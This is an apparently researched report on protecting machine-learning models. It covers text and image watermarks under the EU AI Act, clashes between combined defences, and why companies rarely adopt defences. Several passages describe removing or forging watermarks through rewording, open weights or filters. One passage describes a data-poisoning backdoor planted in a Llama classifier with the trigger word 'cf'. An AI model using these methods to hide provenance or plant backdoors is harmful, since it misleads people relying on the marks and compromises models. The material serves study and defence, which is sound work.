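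| Method | Rarer word when favoured | When not favoured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 45% | 1.5% | 23% |
| Two draws and a key | 19% | 1% | 10% |

In these cases, the green list more than doubles how often the rarer word is used. Drawing two words and using a key to choose between them leaves the rarer word's average frequency unchanged. The words the key favours still appear more often than chance would allow, so a detector can count them as it would count green tokens. If one word has a probability of 99.9%, both draws nearly always produce it, so the key rarely has any effect. Predictable text is therefore still hard to watermark, and Anthropic says its watermark is sparser in factual passages and in code.

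SynthID-Text has two modes. According to Nature Asia, one gives up a little quality for a stronger mark, while the other preserves quality. Google compared marked and unmarked answers in its Gemini chatbot, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). According to Anthropic's summary of the results, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and raters who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side noticed no difference in quality.

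### Marking images and signing files

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph, because tiny changes to many pixels are invisible. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which adds the mark after the picture is finished and therefore works with any image generator. An encoder network alters the pixels slightly, and a decoder network checks for the alteration. By October 2025 Google had used the system to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

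The published tests cover SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. The team asked people to report visible flaws in 1,000 generated pictures and collected 10,000 ratings, half of them for watermarked versions. SynthID-O added fewer flaws than any of the seven rival methods. Two rivals did well on automatic quality scores but badly with the raters, so those scores were a poor substitute for human ratings.

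To test detection, the team altered 10,000 photographs in 30 ways, such as compression, cropping and colour changes. It set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the most severe alterations.

| Alterations | SynthID-O | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several combined, maximum strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

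These are excellent results for everyday editing, but Google ran the comparison itself and the table excludes deliberate attacks. The false positive rate of 0.1% is also much higher than in the text example. A website that scanned a million real photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, so it would need a stricter threshold.

Gowal and colleagues aim for watermarking to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image. They expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, because social networks and search engines may want to check most of what people upload. Research on watermarks commonly ignores detection's computing time.

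Watermarks are usually paired with signed metadata. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software attaches a note to the file recording where the file came from, and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can verify the signature, which becomes invalid if someone alters the note. Camera manufacturers also use C2PA to record where photographs come from.

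A valid signature in an image's metadata is much stronger evidence than a watermark detector's statistical score. But the metadata is stored alongside the image, not in its pixels, so taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format removes it, often by accident. A watermark survives most of these changes. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so when someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email, only a watermark can stay with the text.

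### From reluctance to a legal duty

Google introduced SynthID for images in August 2023 and announced text and video versions in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). OpenAI had developed a text watermark but did not release it. In an October 2025 review of image marking, Gowal and colleagues found that OpenAI had also announced an invisible watermark for DALL-E 3 images without releasing it. Meta and Microsoft had published watermarking models, but Meta had no public service for checking marks. Gowal and colleagues concluded that Google's was the first large system to mark images consistently and tell users about it.

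Dathathri and colleagues blamed the slow adoption of text watermarks on strict requirements for quality, detectability and computational efficiency. That explanation weakened once Google deployed one in Gemini. Competitors could read how it worked, but still held off on watermarking their own text for about two years. They may have worried about losing customers to a rival that didn't watermark its text, a risk that largely disappears when every provider has to do so.

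Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December. Cooley, another law firm, notes that the regulation adding this transition period came into force only on 27 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker.

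The law does not specify how to make a mark, so independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video and documents. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts of up to 200 tokens are exempt. Based on the table above, this cutoff seems sensible for a fairly faint mark, though the mark will still be hard to detect in many longer texts that are predictable.

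The code calls for low error rates but sets no numerical limit. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may test against their own, so two companies could both comply with very different false positive rates. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have required providers to put a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, while the final version treats this as one of several ways to make detectors work together.

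Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds every company whose systems are within its scope. The European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, while a company that does not sign must convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including 103 that signed the section for providers. The Commission's list for that section includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI or xAI.

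### What Anthropic and Google mark

Press accounts in August disagreed about whether Anthropic had started marking Claude's output. On 13 August, Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* (2026) reported that marking had begun, while Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* described it as still to come. Anthropic's own statements support the second account. On a help page preserved by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was "planning" to put the commitments into practice, and on 14 August it wrote that "future" Claude models would carry the watermark.

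By early December, Anthropic's help page listed 19 models whose text carries a watermark, from the new Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. For all but Opus 3, the text is also watermarked when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, probably because with less randomness, fewer word choices depend on the watermarking key. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region, so a European law has also changed text that people read outside Europe.

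Anthropic uses C2PA for files. Claude attaches a signed note to supported types such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can check the note with a free tool.

Google relies on the same two techniques. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) says the company bases its marking work on SynthID and C2PA, and lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Google watermarks all the images its own services generate and has used its text watermark in Gemini since 2024.

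A California law with similar aims took effect the same week as the European one, but Barnes & Thornburg point out that it covers images, video and audio, not text. The spread of text watermarks in 2026 is therefore mostly due to Article 50.

### Finding and reading the marks

Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini even though both companies use SynthID-Text. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that fact-checkers therefore have to upload an image by hand to each company's system to find out whether that company's model made it.

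The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way of sending queries, put a readable signpost in the content to show which detector to use, or build a shared detector. The choice affects accuracy as well as convenience. If someone runs ten independent detectors on every photograph and each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1% of real photographs will trigger at least one. A signpost avoids most of these false positives because it directs each file to a single detector.

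Most people cannot check text for a watermark. The code requires providers to offer free detectors, but lets them restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the technology becomes more reliable. Anthropic restricts access in this way. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully comply even if a person who receives marked content learns nothing from the mark.

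There are good reasons for the restriction, however. Anyone with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a text until the mark disappears, and an untrained user may take a positive result as proof of cheating. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, so a student who had Claude translate their own Polish essay would hand in marked text. Proofreading usually adds too few new words for the watermark to be detected, but a heavier edit might add enough. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask how someone used the model, and United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes a similar point in its title.

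### Open models, removal and forgery

A text watermark is part of the software that picks each word, which a company controls when it serves the model itself. If the company publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines with software that picks words without the watermark key. They can also delete the step that adds a watermark to an image after generation. Developers can try to train the mark into the weights, but users can alter those too. Gowal and colleagues say that security for open models needs more work, especially against attackers who can see how the whole system works.

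The code does little to close this gap. It encourages developers to build watermarking into their models and has providers forbid users from stripping the metadata. For open-source models, the documentation only has to advise against this. Someone who wants unmarked text can therefore use an open model, and marks on commercial services will mostly identify content from people who are not trying to hide its origin, though these still include many students, office workers and careless spammers.

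Watermarks on commercial services are also vulnerable to removal. CREATe, a research centre for copyright law, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's text watermark. Such a tool does not need to break the key, because having another model reword the text is enough. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark and argues that it is then debatable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a person rewrote the text but weak if a second model did.

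In a forgery, the attacker adds a mark to something the model did not make. A politician's opponents could put Google's watermark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. Forging a text watermark requires no technical skill, because the forger can ask a marked model to translate or reword someone else's writing. Signatories to the code must test their marks against copying, removal and tampering, but the code does not set the share of attacks a mark must survive. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. One precaution is to limit how many queries a user can send to the detector.

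Signed metadata is harder to forge than a watermark because the forger would need the company's secret key. Both can be removed, metadata much more easily, so the absence of a mark doesn't show that a file is authentic.

### The dispute over writing quality

When Anthropic announced its watermark, some people claimed that it would make Claude's writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected the claim. The effect on quality depends on the method. A green list with a high δ pushes a model towards words it would otherwise rarely produce, and the strict version can exclude the only correct word. SynthID-Text's quality-preserving mode is designed to avoid this, and the Gemini test found no loss of quality that users noticed. Anthropic also reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

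Watermarks may also reduce the variety of a model's output. Gowal and colleagues warn that some image watermarks can make a generator's pictures less diverse even when they preserve the quality of each picture. Text could have a similar problem, because the same few preceding words and the same key always favour the same next word. Someone who asks for a hundred stories might find certain phrases recurring. Most of the published evidence comes from ratings of single answers, which cannot show this repetition. A better test would generate many answers to the same prompt, with and without the watermark, and compare the variety in each set.

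## Combining defences on one model

A hospital that sells access to a scan classifier may want it to resist altered images, keep patients' records private and carry a watermark in case someone steals it. Researchers mostly test defences one at a time, so a developer who needs several cannot tell from the usual results whether they will work together. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 small image classifiers to test pairs of defences. They counted a pair as conflicting if combining the defences lowered clean or robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with one defence alone, or lowered the share of watermark triggers the model recognised by more than 30 points.

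### How defences interfere

A trigger watermark works only if the model memorises a few odd examples with arbitrary labels, and DP-SGD limits this kind of memorisation. The model misclassifies the triggers at first, so their gradients are large. Clipping shrinks these gradients heavily, and the added noise hides much of what remains.

Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer everywhere within a distance *r* of each training image. This may smooth away a trigger, because its label is arbitrary, or the network may keep the trigger and bend its decision boundaries around it. Szyller and Asokan suspect that triggers lie close to ordinary images in the network's internal representation, which would make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that leads to a wrong answer.

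Developers can combine adversarial training with DP-SGD without breaking the privacy guarantee. They build each adversarial example from one record and the current weights, so clipping still limits that record's contribution, provided the network processes records separately. Accuracy is harder to preserve, because adversarial training needs a bigger network and DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so a bigger network gets more noise in total. Attacks also raise the loss, which tends to lengthen the gradients, so clipping removes more of them. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment by Hayes and colleagues in which models trained with both methods generalised worse. It also lists several attempts to improve the result by changing the training objective.

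One defence can also increase the need for another. Szyller and Asokan cite earlier work showing that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. A developer who uses adversarial training on a model trained on patient data may therefore have a stronger reason to use differential privacy.

Duddu and colleagues calculate the computation for a combination by adding up what each defence needs alone. That is reasonable for defences that run separately, but adversarial training and DP-SGD share a training loop. Ten attack steps multiply the computation per example by about 11, and the developer has to run them on every example that DP-SGD processes. A run like VaultGemma's, with about 26 times the usual number of tokens, would therefore take roughly 11 × 26 = 286 times the usual computation. Clipping adds much less, because only the final pass, which updates the weights, needs it.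 If clipping doubles the computation for that pass, the total per example rises from 11 to 12 times the usual amount.

### Measured pairs

Szyller and Asokan used 100 triggers for watermarking, set ε to 3 for DP-SGD, and allowed changes of up to 10/255 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
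|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers recognised, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Triggers recognised, with DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Triggers recognised, with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy, with the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |

On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD destroyed the watermark, leaving trigger matches near the 10% that an unrelated model would get by chance. The private model was also nearly useless, with 38% clean accuracy against 92% for an undefended one. The 30 and 36 matches in the other two results would still be strong evidence of copying, since an unrelated model has only about a one in three million chance of matching 28 of 100 randomly labelled triggers. But a thief would not have to weaken the watermark much further to escape detection.

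When watermarking was combined with adversarial training, the watermark survived but the model became less robust. Later papers by Duddu and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues wrongly cite this result as evidence that adversarial training suppresses watermarks. An owner who checked only the triggers would miss the loss of robustness and think the combination had worked.

The size of the loss on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. Szyller and Asokan report a robust accuracy of 82% at 10/255, while the best model on RobustBench, a far larger network, achieves 73.71% at the easier limit of 8/255. Their attack was probably weak, and a stronger one might show a different loss.

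They also tested two other ways to trace stolen work. Radioactive data is a dataset watermark that slightly alters many training images so the owner can recognise a model trained on them. It survived DP-SGD because the altered images all push the model in a similar direction, but adversarial training, which alters every image in a similar way, removed it. Dataset inference, a fingerprint that checks whether a suspect model behaves as if it was trained on the owner's data, survived both defences. However, when the team split CIFAR-10 in half and trained a model on each half, the fingerprint wrongly identified one model as a copy of the other.

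Changing the settings did not resolve the conflicts. The private models recognised fewer than half of the triggers at all three values of ε. Using fewer triggers with adversarial training preserved more robustness but weakened the proof of ownership.

Training on the triggers separately, without clipping or noise, worked better. Recognition returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion-MNIST, and rose from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10. Szyller and Asokan question whether such a model still counts as private. The guarantee for the private records should hold if the owner chooses the triggers without using those records, because the extra training steps then reveal nothing more about the records. The same method helped adversarial training only slightly, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 69%.

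### Do different stages prevent conflicts?

Under one simple rule, two defences work together if they act at different stages and clash if they act at the same one. The stages are preparing the data, training the model, and using or modifying the finished model. The rule is attractive because a developer can apply it without running experiments.

The trigger watermark is a counterexample, since the owner adds it to the data before DP-SGD or adversarial training begins. Duddu and colleagues found more counterexamples when they tested 30 new pairs of defences on clothing pictures and small photographs of faces. Pruning a finished model can remove backdoors, which are hidden responses planted through the training data. But when they pruned adversarially trained models, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces. They suspect that the weights storing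 the backdoor overlap with those that provide robustness.

The rule also excludes compatible pairs. All six new pairs that acted at the same stage worked together, including a dataset watermark and a model watermark that both go into the training data.

The rule missed all 11 conflicts among the 30 new pairs and eight pairs from earlier research. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the compatible pairs classified correctly and the conflicts classified correctly. The rule scored 40% on the earlier pairs and 36% on the new ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

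Duddu and colleagues propose a better method, Def\Con, which looks for the cause of a conflict:

- If the defences act at different stages, the developer checks whether the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. A trigger watermark is a backdoor put to good use, so it should clash with anything that removes backdoors.
- If they act at the same stage, the developer checks whether the later one changes the whole model or dataset, which could overwrite the earlier one.

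Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90% on the earlier pairs, but the team had used earlier research to design it. The 30 new pairs are a fairer test, and there it scored 81%, or 86% after better settings resolved one conflict. It still missed two of the remaining seven conflicts, approving pairs that did not work. This is more dangerous than rejecting a pair that works, because a developer may skip further testing.

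Only two of the new pairs draw both defences from adversarial training, DP-SGD and ownership watermarking. Most of the others involve fairness, explanations of a model's decisions or protection against tampered training data. The team left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would mean modifying the defences or training in an unusual way. One of the ten was adversarial training with DP-SGD, the combination the hospital would need. Def\Con predicts that these two defences conflict, but the team didn't test the prediction.

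### Combinations that work

Both new pairs worked. Each included DAWN, a watermark that gives wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries, here 0.2%. The mark appears only in an imitation trained on those answers, so DP-SGD and adversarial training have nothing to erase from the original model. With DP-SGD at ε = 1.36, the imitation of the clothing classifier reproduced every mark, and clean accuracy was 86.8%, the same as with DP-SGD alone. With adversarial training, the marks also survived and robust accuracy did not fall. Adding explanations as a third defence caused no conflict. However, DAWN does not help an owner if a thief copies the weights file.

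Certified robustness and DP can also be compatible. Duddu and colleagues describe a method that combines randomized smoothing with DP-SGD by averaging the gradients from several altered copies of a record before clipping. Clipping then keeps the record's total contribution within the same limit, however many copies the developer uses.

Sharma and colleagues built Landseer to test larger combinations of defences. It packages each defence with the software it needs, runs the combinations automatically and reuses any steps they share. From 11 defences, it produced more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. Defences that act before or during training interfered with others in over 95% of the combinations that included them.

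The harm is smaller than that figure suggests, because Landseer counts any change of more than 2% in a measure as interference, even an improvement. Szyller and Asokan, by contrast, allowed drops of 10 or 30 points. Each defence also kept its designers' training settings, so mismatched settings may cause some of the interference.

Different thresholds and measures may also explain why the studies disagree about fingerprints. Sharma and colleagues found that dataset inference conflicted with both DP-SGD and adversarial training, whereas Szyller and Asokan had found no conflict with either. Developers therefore cannot safely rely on a finding that two defences are compatible without checking how the researchers measured compatibility.

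The order of defences within a stage can also matter. In some larger combinations, removing outliers from the training data before planting a watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards. Later removal may delete the watermark's triggers, which are themselves outliers. Two defences with the same aim can reinforce each other. For example, adding a second robustness defence to an adversarially trained model substantially improved its robust accuracy.

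Conflicts are harder to avoid when several companies contribute to a model. Szyller and Asokan describe a developer who buys marked data and uses a training service that adds its own watermark. If the developer also uses adversarial training, that training erases the data seller's mark, and the service's watermark makes the model less robust. They recommend that suppliers disclose which kinds of training are incompatible with their marks.

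### From small image models to language models

In a 2025 talk, Asokan said that deploying several defences at once still "needs work". There is especially little evidence for language models. Duddu and colleagues tested no language models, and only four of their 11 defences were suitable for a table of census records.

Waheed and colleagues provide one of the few direct tests. Their library, Amulet, lets a developer apply a defence against one threat and measure how it affects the model's vulnerability to another. They fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker had inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training examples and given those examples the same label. The table shows how often the trained model gave that label to new reviews containing the word.

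| Training examples with the trigger | Without DP | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The team studied this as an attack, but an owner could plant a watermark the same way. With 67 examples, DP-SGD suppressed the trigger almost completely, as it had on the CIFAR-10 classifier. With 3,367, it had hardly any effect, because DP-SGD limits what each record contributes and thousands of records were reinforcing the same trigger. The conflict between DP and watermarks therefore seems to extend to larger models, but an owner may be able to avoid it by repeating one trigger many times. This would not help with triggers that each have their own random label, because they do not reinforce one another.

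Waheed and colleagues also tested a repeated trigger against ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place. ONION reduced the trigger's success rate to about 8%, no matter how many examples contained the trigger, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. A thief could use such a filter to hide the watermark, and an owner who installed one to stop attackers might disable their own watermark.

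The model in this experiment only chose between two labels, and the team trained small add-on matrices instead of all its weights. A chatbot that writes long answers could behave differently. Amulet's tests of adversarial training were also limited to small models. On CIFAR-10, an imitation agreed with the adversarially trained original on about 87% of inputs when *r* was 0.10 of the brightness scale, about eight percentage points more than when *r* was 0.03. This suggests that adversarial training could make a model easier to steal, but the original was only about 62% accurate at the larger *r*, so an imitation of it would be less useful.

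Output watermarks should be easier to combine with the other defences, because they act on the choice of words after training. Anthropic already trains models to resist injected instructions and watermarks their text. None of these studies measured how such combinations affect detection, which could become easier or harder. DP tends to spread probability over more possible next words, which should give a watermark more choices to influence. Adversarial training may lead a chatbot to give more short, standard refusals, which offer few such choices.

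## What practitioners say stops them

Few companies combine defences. Researchers who interviewed people building models at ordinary companies found that most used no defence of this kind and that many had never heard of the attacks.

### Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations

In the best-known early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations how they protected their models. At each one they questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who at some small organisations were the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity.

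All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about their tools. Of the other 25, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which conflicts with its table. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

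Ordinary training with popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch does not protect models from manipulation, but many security analysts assumed that models built with them were already safe. Ten organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness.

The organisations also worried about different attacks from the ones researchers study most. When Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most, ten chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. None of the four defences is mainly designed to stop poisoning, although DP-SGD can weaken it.

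One engineer did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know how well a system would perform and how it might fail. The team used answers like this to list what was missing, including a searchable catalogue of attacks, examples of secure and insecure code, automatic attack tests before a model is released, monitoring, and plans for responding to an attack. Most of these are normal practice in software security, and very few depend on a better training method.

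### Twenty-one data scientists and engineers

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why defences are lacking. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid $89 for interviews averaging 80 minutes. The advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people especially interested in it. The participants' work included predicting property prices, forecasting sales and transcribing conference calls.

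Nearly half of the practitioners did not know about adversarial machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and nobody monitored a model for attacks. In other tests, one promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model, and others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Tests like these catch accidental failures but are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that PGD finds.

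Some participants knew about the attacks but misunderstood them. One, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples, but ordinary queries can be enough. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team to stop any attack, although a customer with normal access could extract information from the model's answers.

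Responsibility for protecting models was mostly unassigned. Participants variously said it was a job for the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Only one reported a dedicated team. Model builders rarely worked with security staff, and often did not know how another team had collected or cleaned their data. Company training covered passwords and phishing, but not attacks on models.

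One participant said projects were too rushed to leave time or energy for defences. A defence contractor, whose team did take these attacks seriously, thought the necessary specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could otherwise ruin the project. A fourth said a bank would not, because errors cost it money. This participant said the security staff should adapt instead of the modellers.

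These answers are good evidence about awareness and responsibility, but much weaker evidence about computation and accuracy. Only one of the 21 had implemented a defence, so the others were mostly guessing what would stop them. Someone who has just learned what an adversarial example is cannot know how adversarial training would affect their model. Mink and colleagues also aimed to identify obstacles rather than measure how common they are, and they warn that freelancers on Upwork may not be typical.

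*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, found similar levels of awareness. While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. Organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference, although large companies should have had more safeguards if money and staff were the main obstacles. The survey counted measures such as documentation and incident response, which are much cheaper than adversarial training, so it provides little evidence about who could afford the expensive defences.

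### Industry and academia compared

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals online and tested 15 students in person. They recruited the professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through their own university's alumni message board, so at least some of the answers may be about three years older than the paper.

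The team had five hypotheses about the professionals:

- Their background in security, machine learning or privacy affects how much they worry about attacks.
- They learn about attacks through "capture the flag" contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles.
- Their companies' policies deal properly with the threat.
- Non-technical factors such as time, ethics and money affect whether companies adopt security practices.
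- Technical factors such as accuracy, time and performance do too.

Nobody mentioned learning from the contests, and the answers did not support the hypothesis about company policies. Asked what a security requirement would affect most, 68% (about eight people) said accuracy, while time and general performance each got 16% (about two people). The question was about security in general, so the answers could refer to anything from DP-SGD to checking the training data. Among the non-technical factors, participants rated ethics highest, then convenience, then money. Kakkad and colleagues consider this consistent with both of their hypotheses about adoption, but it is weak support for the idea that money is a major barrier.

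The paper reports that people with a background in security, or an education in privacy, were more concerned about attacks, but its statistics do not support this. Fisher's exact test, which the team meant to use, adds up the probabilities of every possible result at least as unlikely as the observed one. The team used only the probability of the observed result. The full test gives p-values of 0.80 for work experience in security, 0.07 for education in security and 0.73 for education in privacy, all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

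The students tried two contest puzzles that the team had built. Twelve of the 15 solved the first, which involved training a simple model, but none solved the second, which required them to poison a chatbot's training data within 15 minutes. Nearly all had played in earlier contests, but only one said those had taught them anything about adversarial machine learning.

### Missing, unknown and unsuitable tools

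"We don't have the right tools" can mean that no tool exists, that the company has not heard of an existing tool, or that an existing tool does not work in the company's product. These problems need different solutions, but they are often grouped together in the interviews.

Some tools really are missing, such as a robustness certificate for a chatbot's answers. Only more research can fix that.

Other tools exist, but the people who need them do not know about them. Kumar and colleagues name three toolkits that could already test a model by attacking it: CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Only five of the organisations they studied had a working knowledge of the field, so at least 17 of the 22 that lacked tools would have struggled to judge what was available. None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any such toolkit. Several said they would look for defences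 in the libraries and cloud services they already used, so adding defences there would probably help more than another research paper.

A developer may also find a tool but be unable to use it. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said that reproducing a research paper's results was never straightforward. Sharma and colleagues had similar trouble with published defences when they built Landseer. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers test most defences in isolation, while commercial systems increasingly retrieve documents and operate other software. Methods tested on small datasets may fail at industrial scale.

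Lack of awareness comes first in the interviews partly because people who have never tried a defence have not yet faced the difficulties of using it. Better publicity would therefore solve only part of the problem. A developer who learns about adversarial training will still have to pay for the extra computation.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2026

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library from IBM Research, now hosted by a foundation for open-source AI projects. A developer can use it to attack a model, measure how often the attacks succeed, add a defence and repeat the test. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (March 2026) counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, covering manipulated inputs, poisoned data, model theft and leaks of training data. The library works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and several other frameworks. Cankurt says it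 handles images, tables, audio and video, but does not list text. ART also has a tool for certified training, and a change log kept by the software-security firm Safety records the addition of adversarial training with interval bound propagation.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is still available and widely downloaded, but its maintenance has slowed. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest. It recorded 27,716 downloads in 30 days, but that includes automated downloads by testing systems, so the number of users is certainly smaller. The previous version added support for newer object-detection models and dropped support for two outdated frameworks, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*.

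A serious flaw reported in one of ART's components in May 2026 could let a malicious model file run an attacker's code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version in July. The flaw does not affect every use of the library, but a company's security team could reasonably hesitate to approve ART. It should still be useful to a developer testing an image classifier on a separate machine, but it is harder to recommend as a permanent part of a commercial system.

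### Companies that rent a language model

Most of these studies concern people who build their own predictive models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners but excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. By 2026 a large share of companies using AI worked only with such tools, and they face a different obstacle because they cannot retrain the models they rent.

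Newer surveys cover these companies, but their questions are broader. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department, found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had practices for managing its security risks. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports a much higher figure from its 2026 survey, in which 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes 40% that did so periodically and 24% that did so only once.

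The difference probably comes largely from who answered. The British survey aims to represent businesses of all sizes, and includes some that were only thinking about AI. The Forum questioned 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Such people are likely to work for organisations that take security seriously. An "assessment" could also range from a questionnaire sent to the supplier to a full simulated attack. The rise from 37% to 64% suggests that awareness is improving, but not that more companies are using any of the four defences.

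Lack of awareness cannot explain why some practitioners do not use safeguards they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews with staff who use language models to help monitor companies' networks for attacks. Nearly all recommended having the model look up relevant documents before answering, to reduce false statements, but only one reported doing it. Some recommended running models on the company's own machines to prevent data leaks, but used commercial cloud models themselves.

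*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harmful behaviour or did closely related work. It identifies resistance and inertia in their organisations among the reasons testing was less effective than it could be, and recommends testing throughout development. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of this work.

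Researchers depend on interviews because they can rarely watch the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains that companies often test their models under confidentiality. Its interviewers therefore based their questions on datasets and papers that the participants had published, to make them less likely to idealise their work. Studies without such a check rely more on participants' own accounts, and people may exaggerate their precautions or blame a lack of time for something they never considered.

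Only a handful of laboratories employ people who could explain why a language model provider trains its main model against injected instructions but not with differential privacy. None of these studies reports asking those people.

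## Guidance, standards and legal duties

Governments and standards bodies have published a great deal of advice on AI security since 2023, but very little of it is complete enough to tell an engineer which defence to use, what measurable target to meet and how to test whether the model meets it.

### The advice available in 2024

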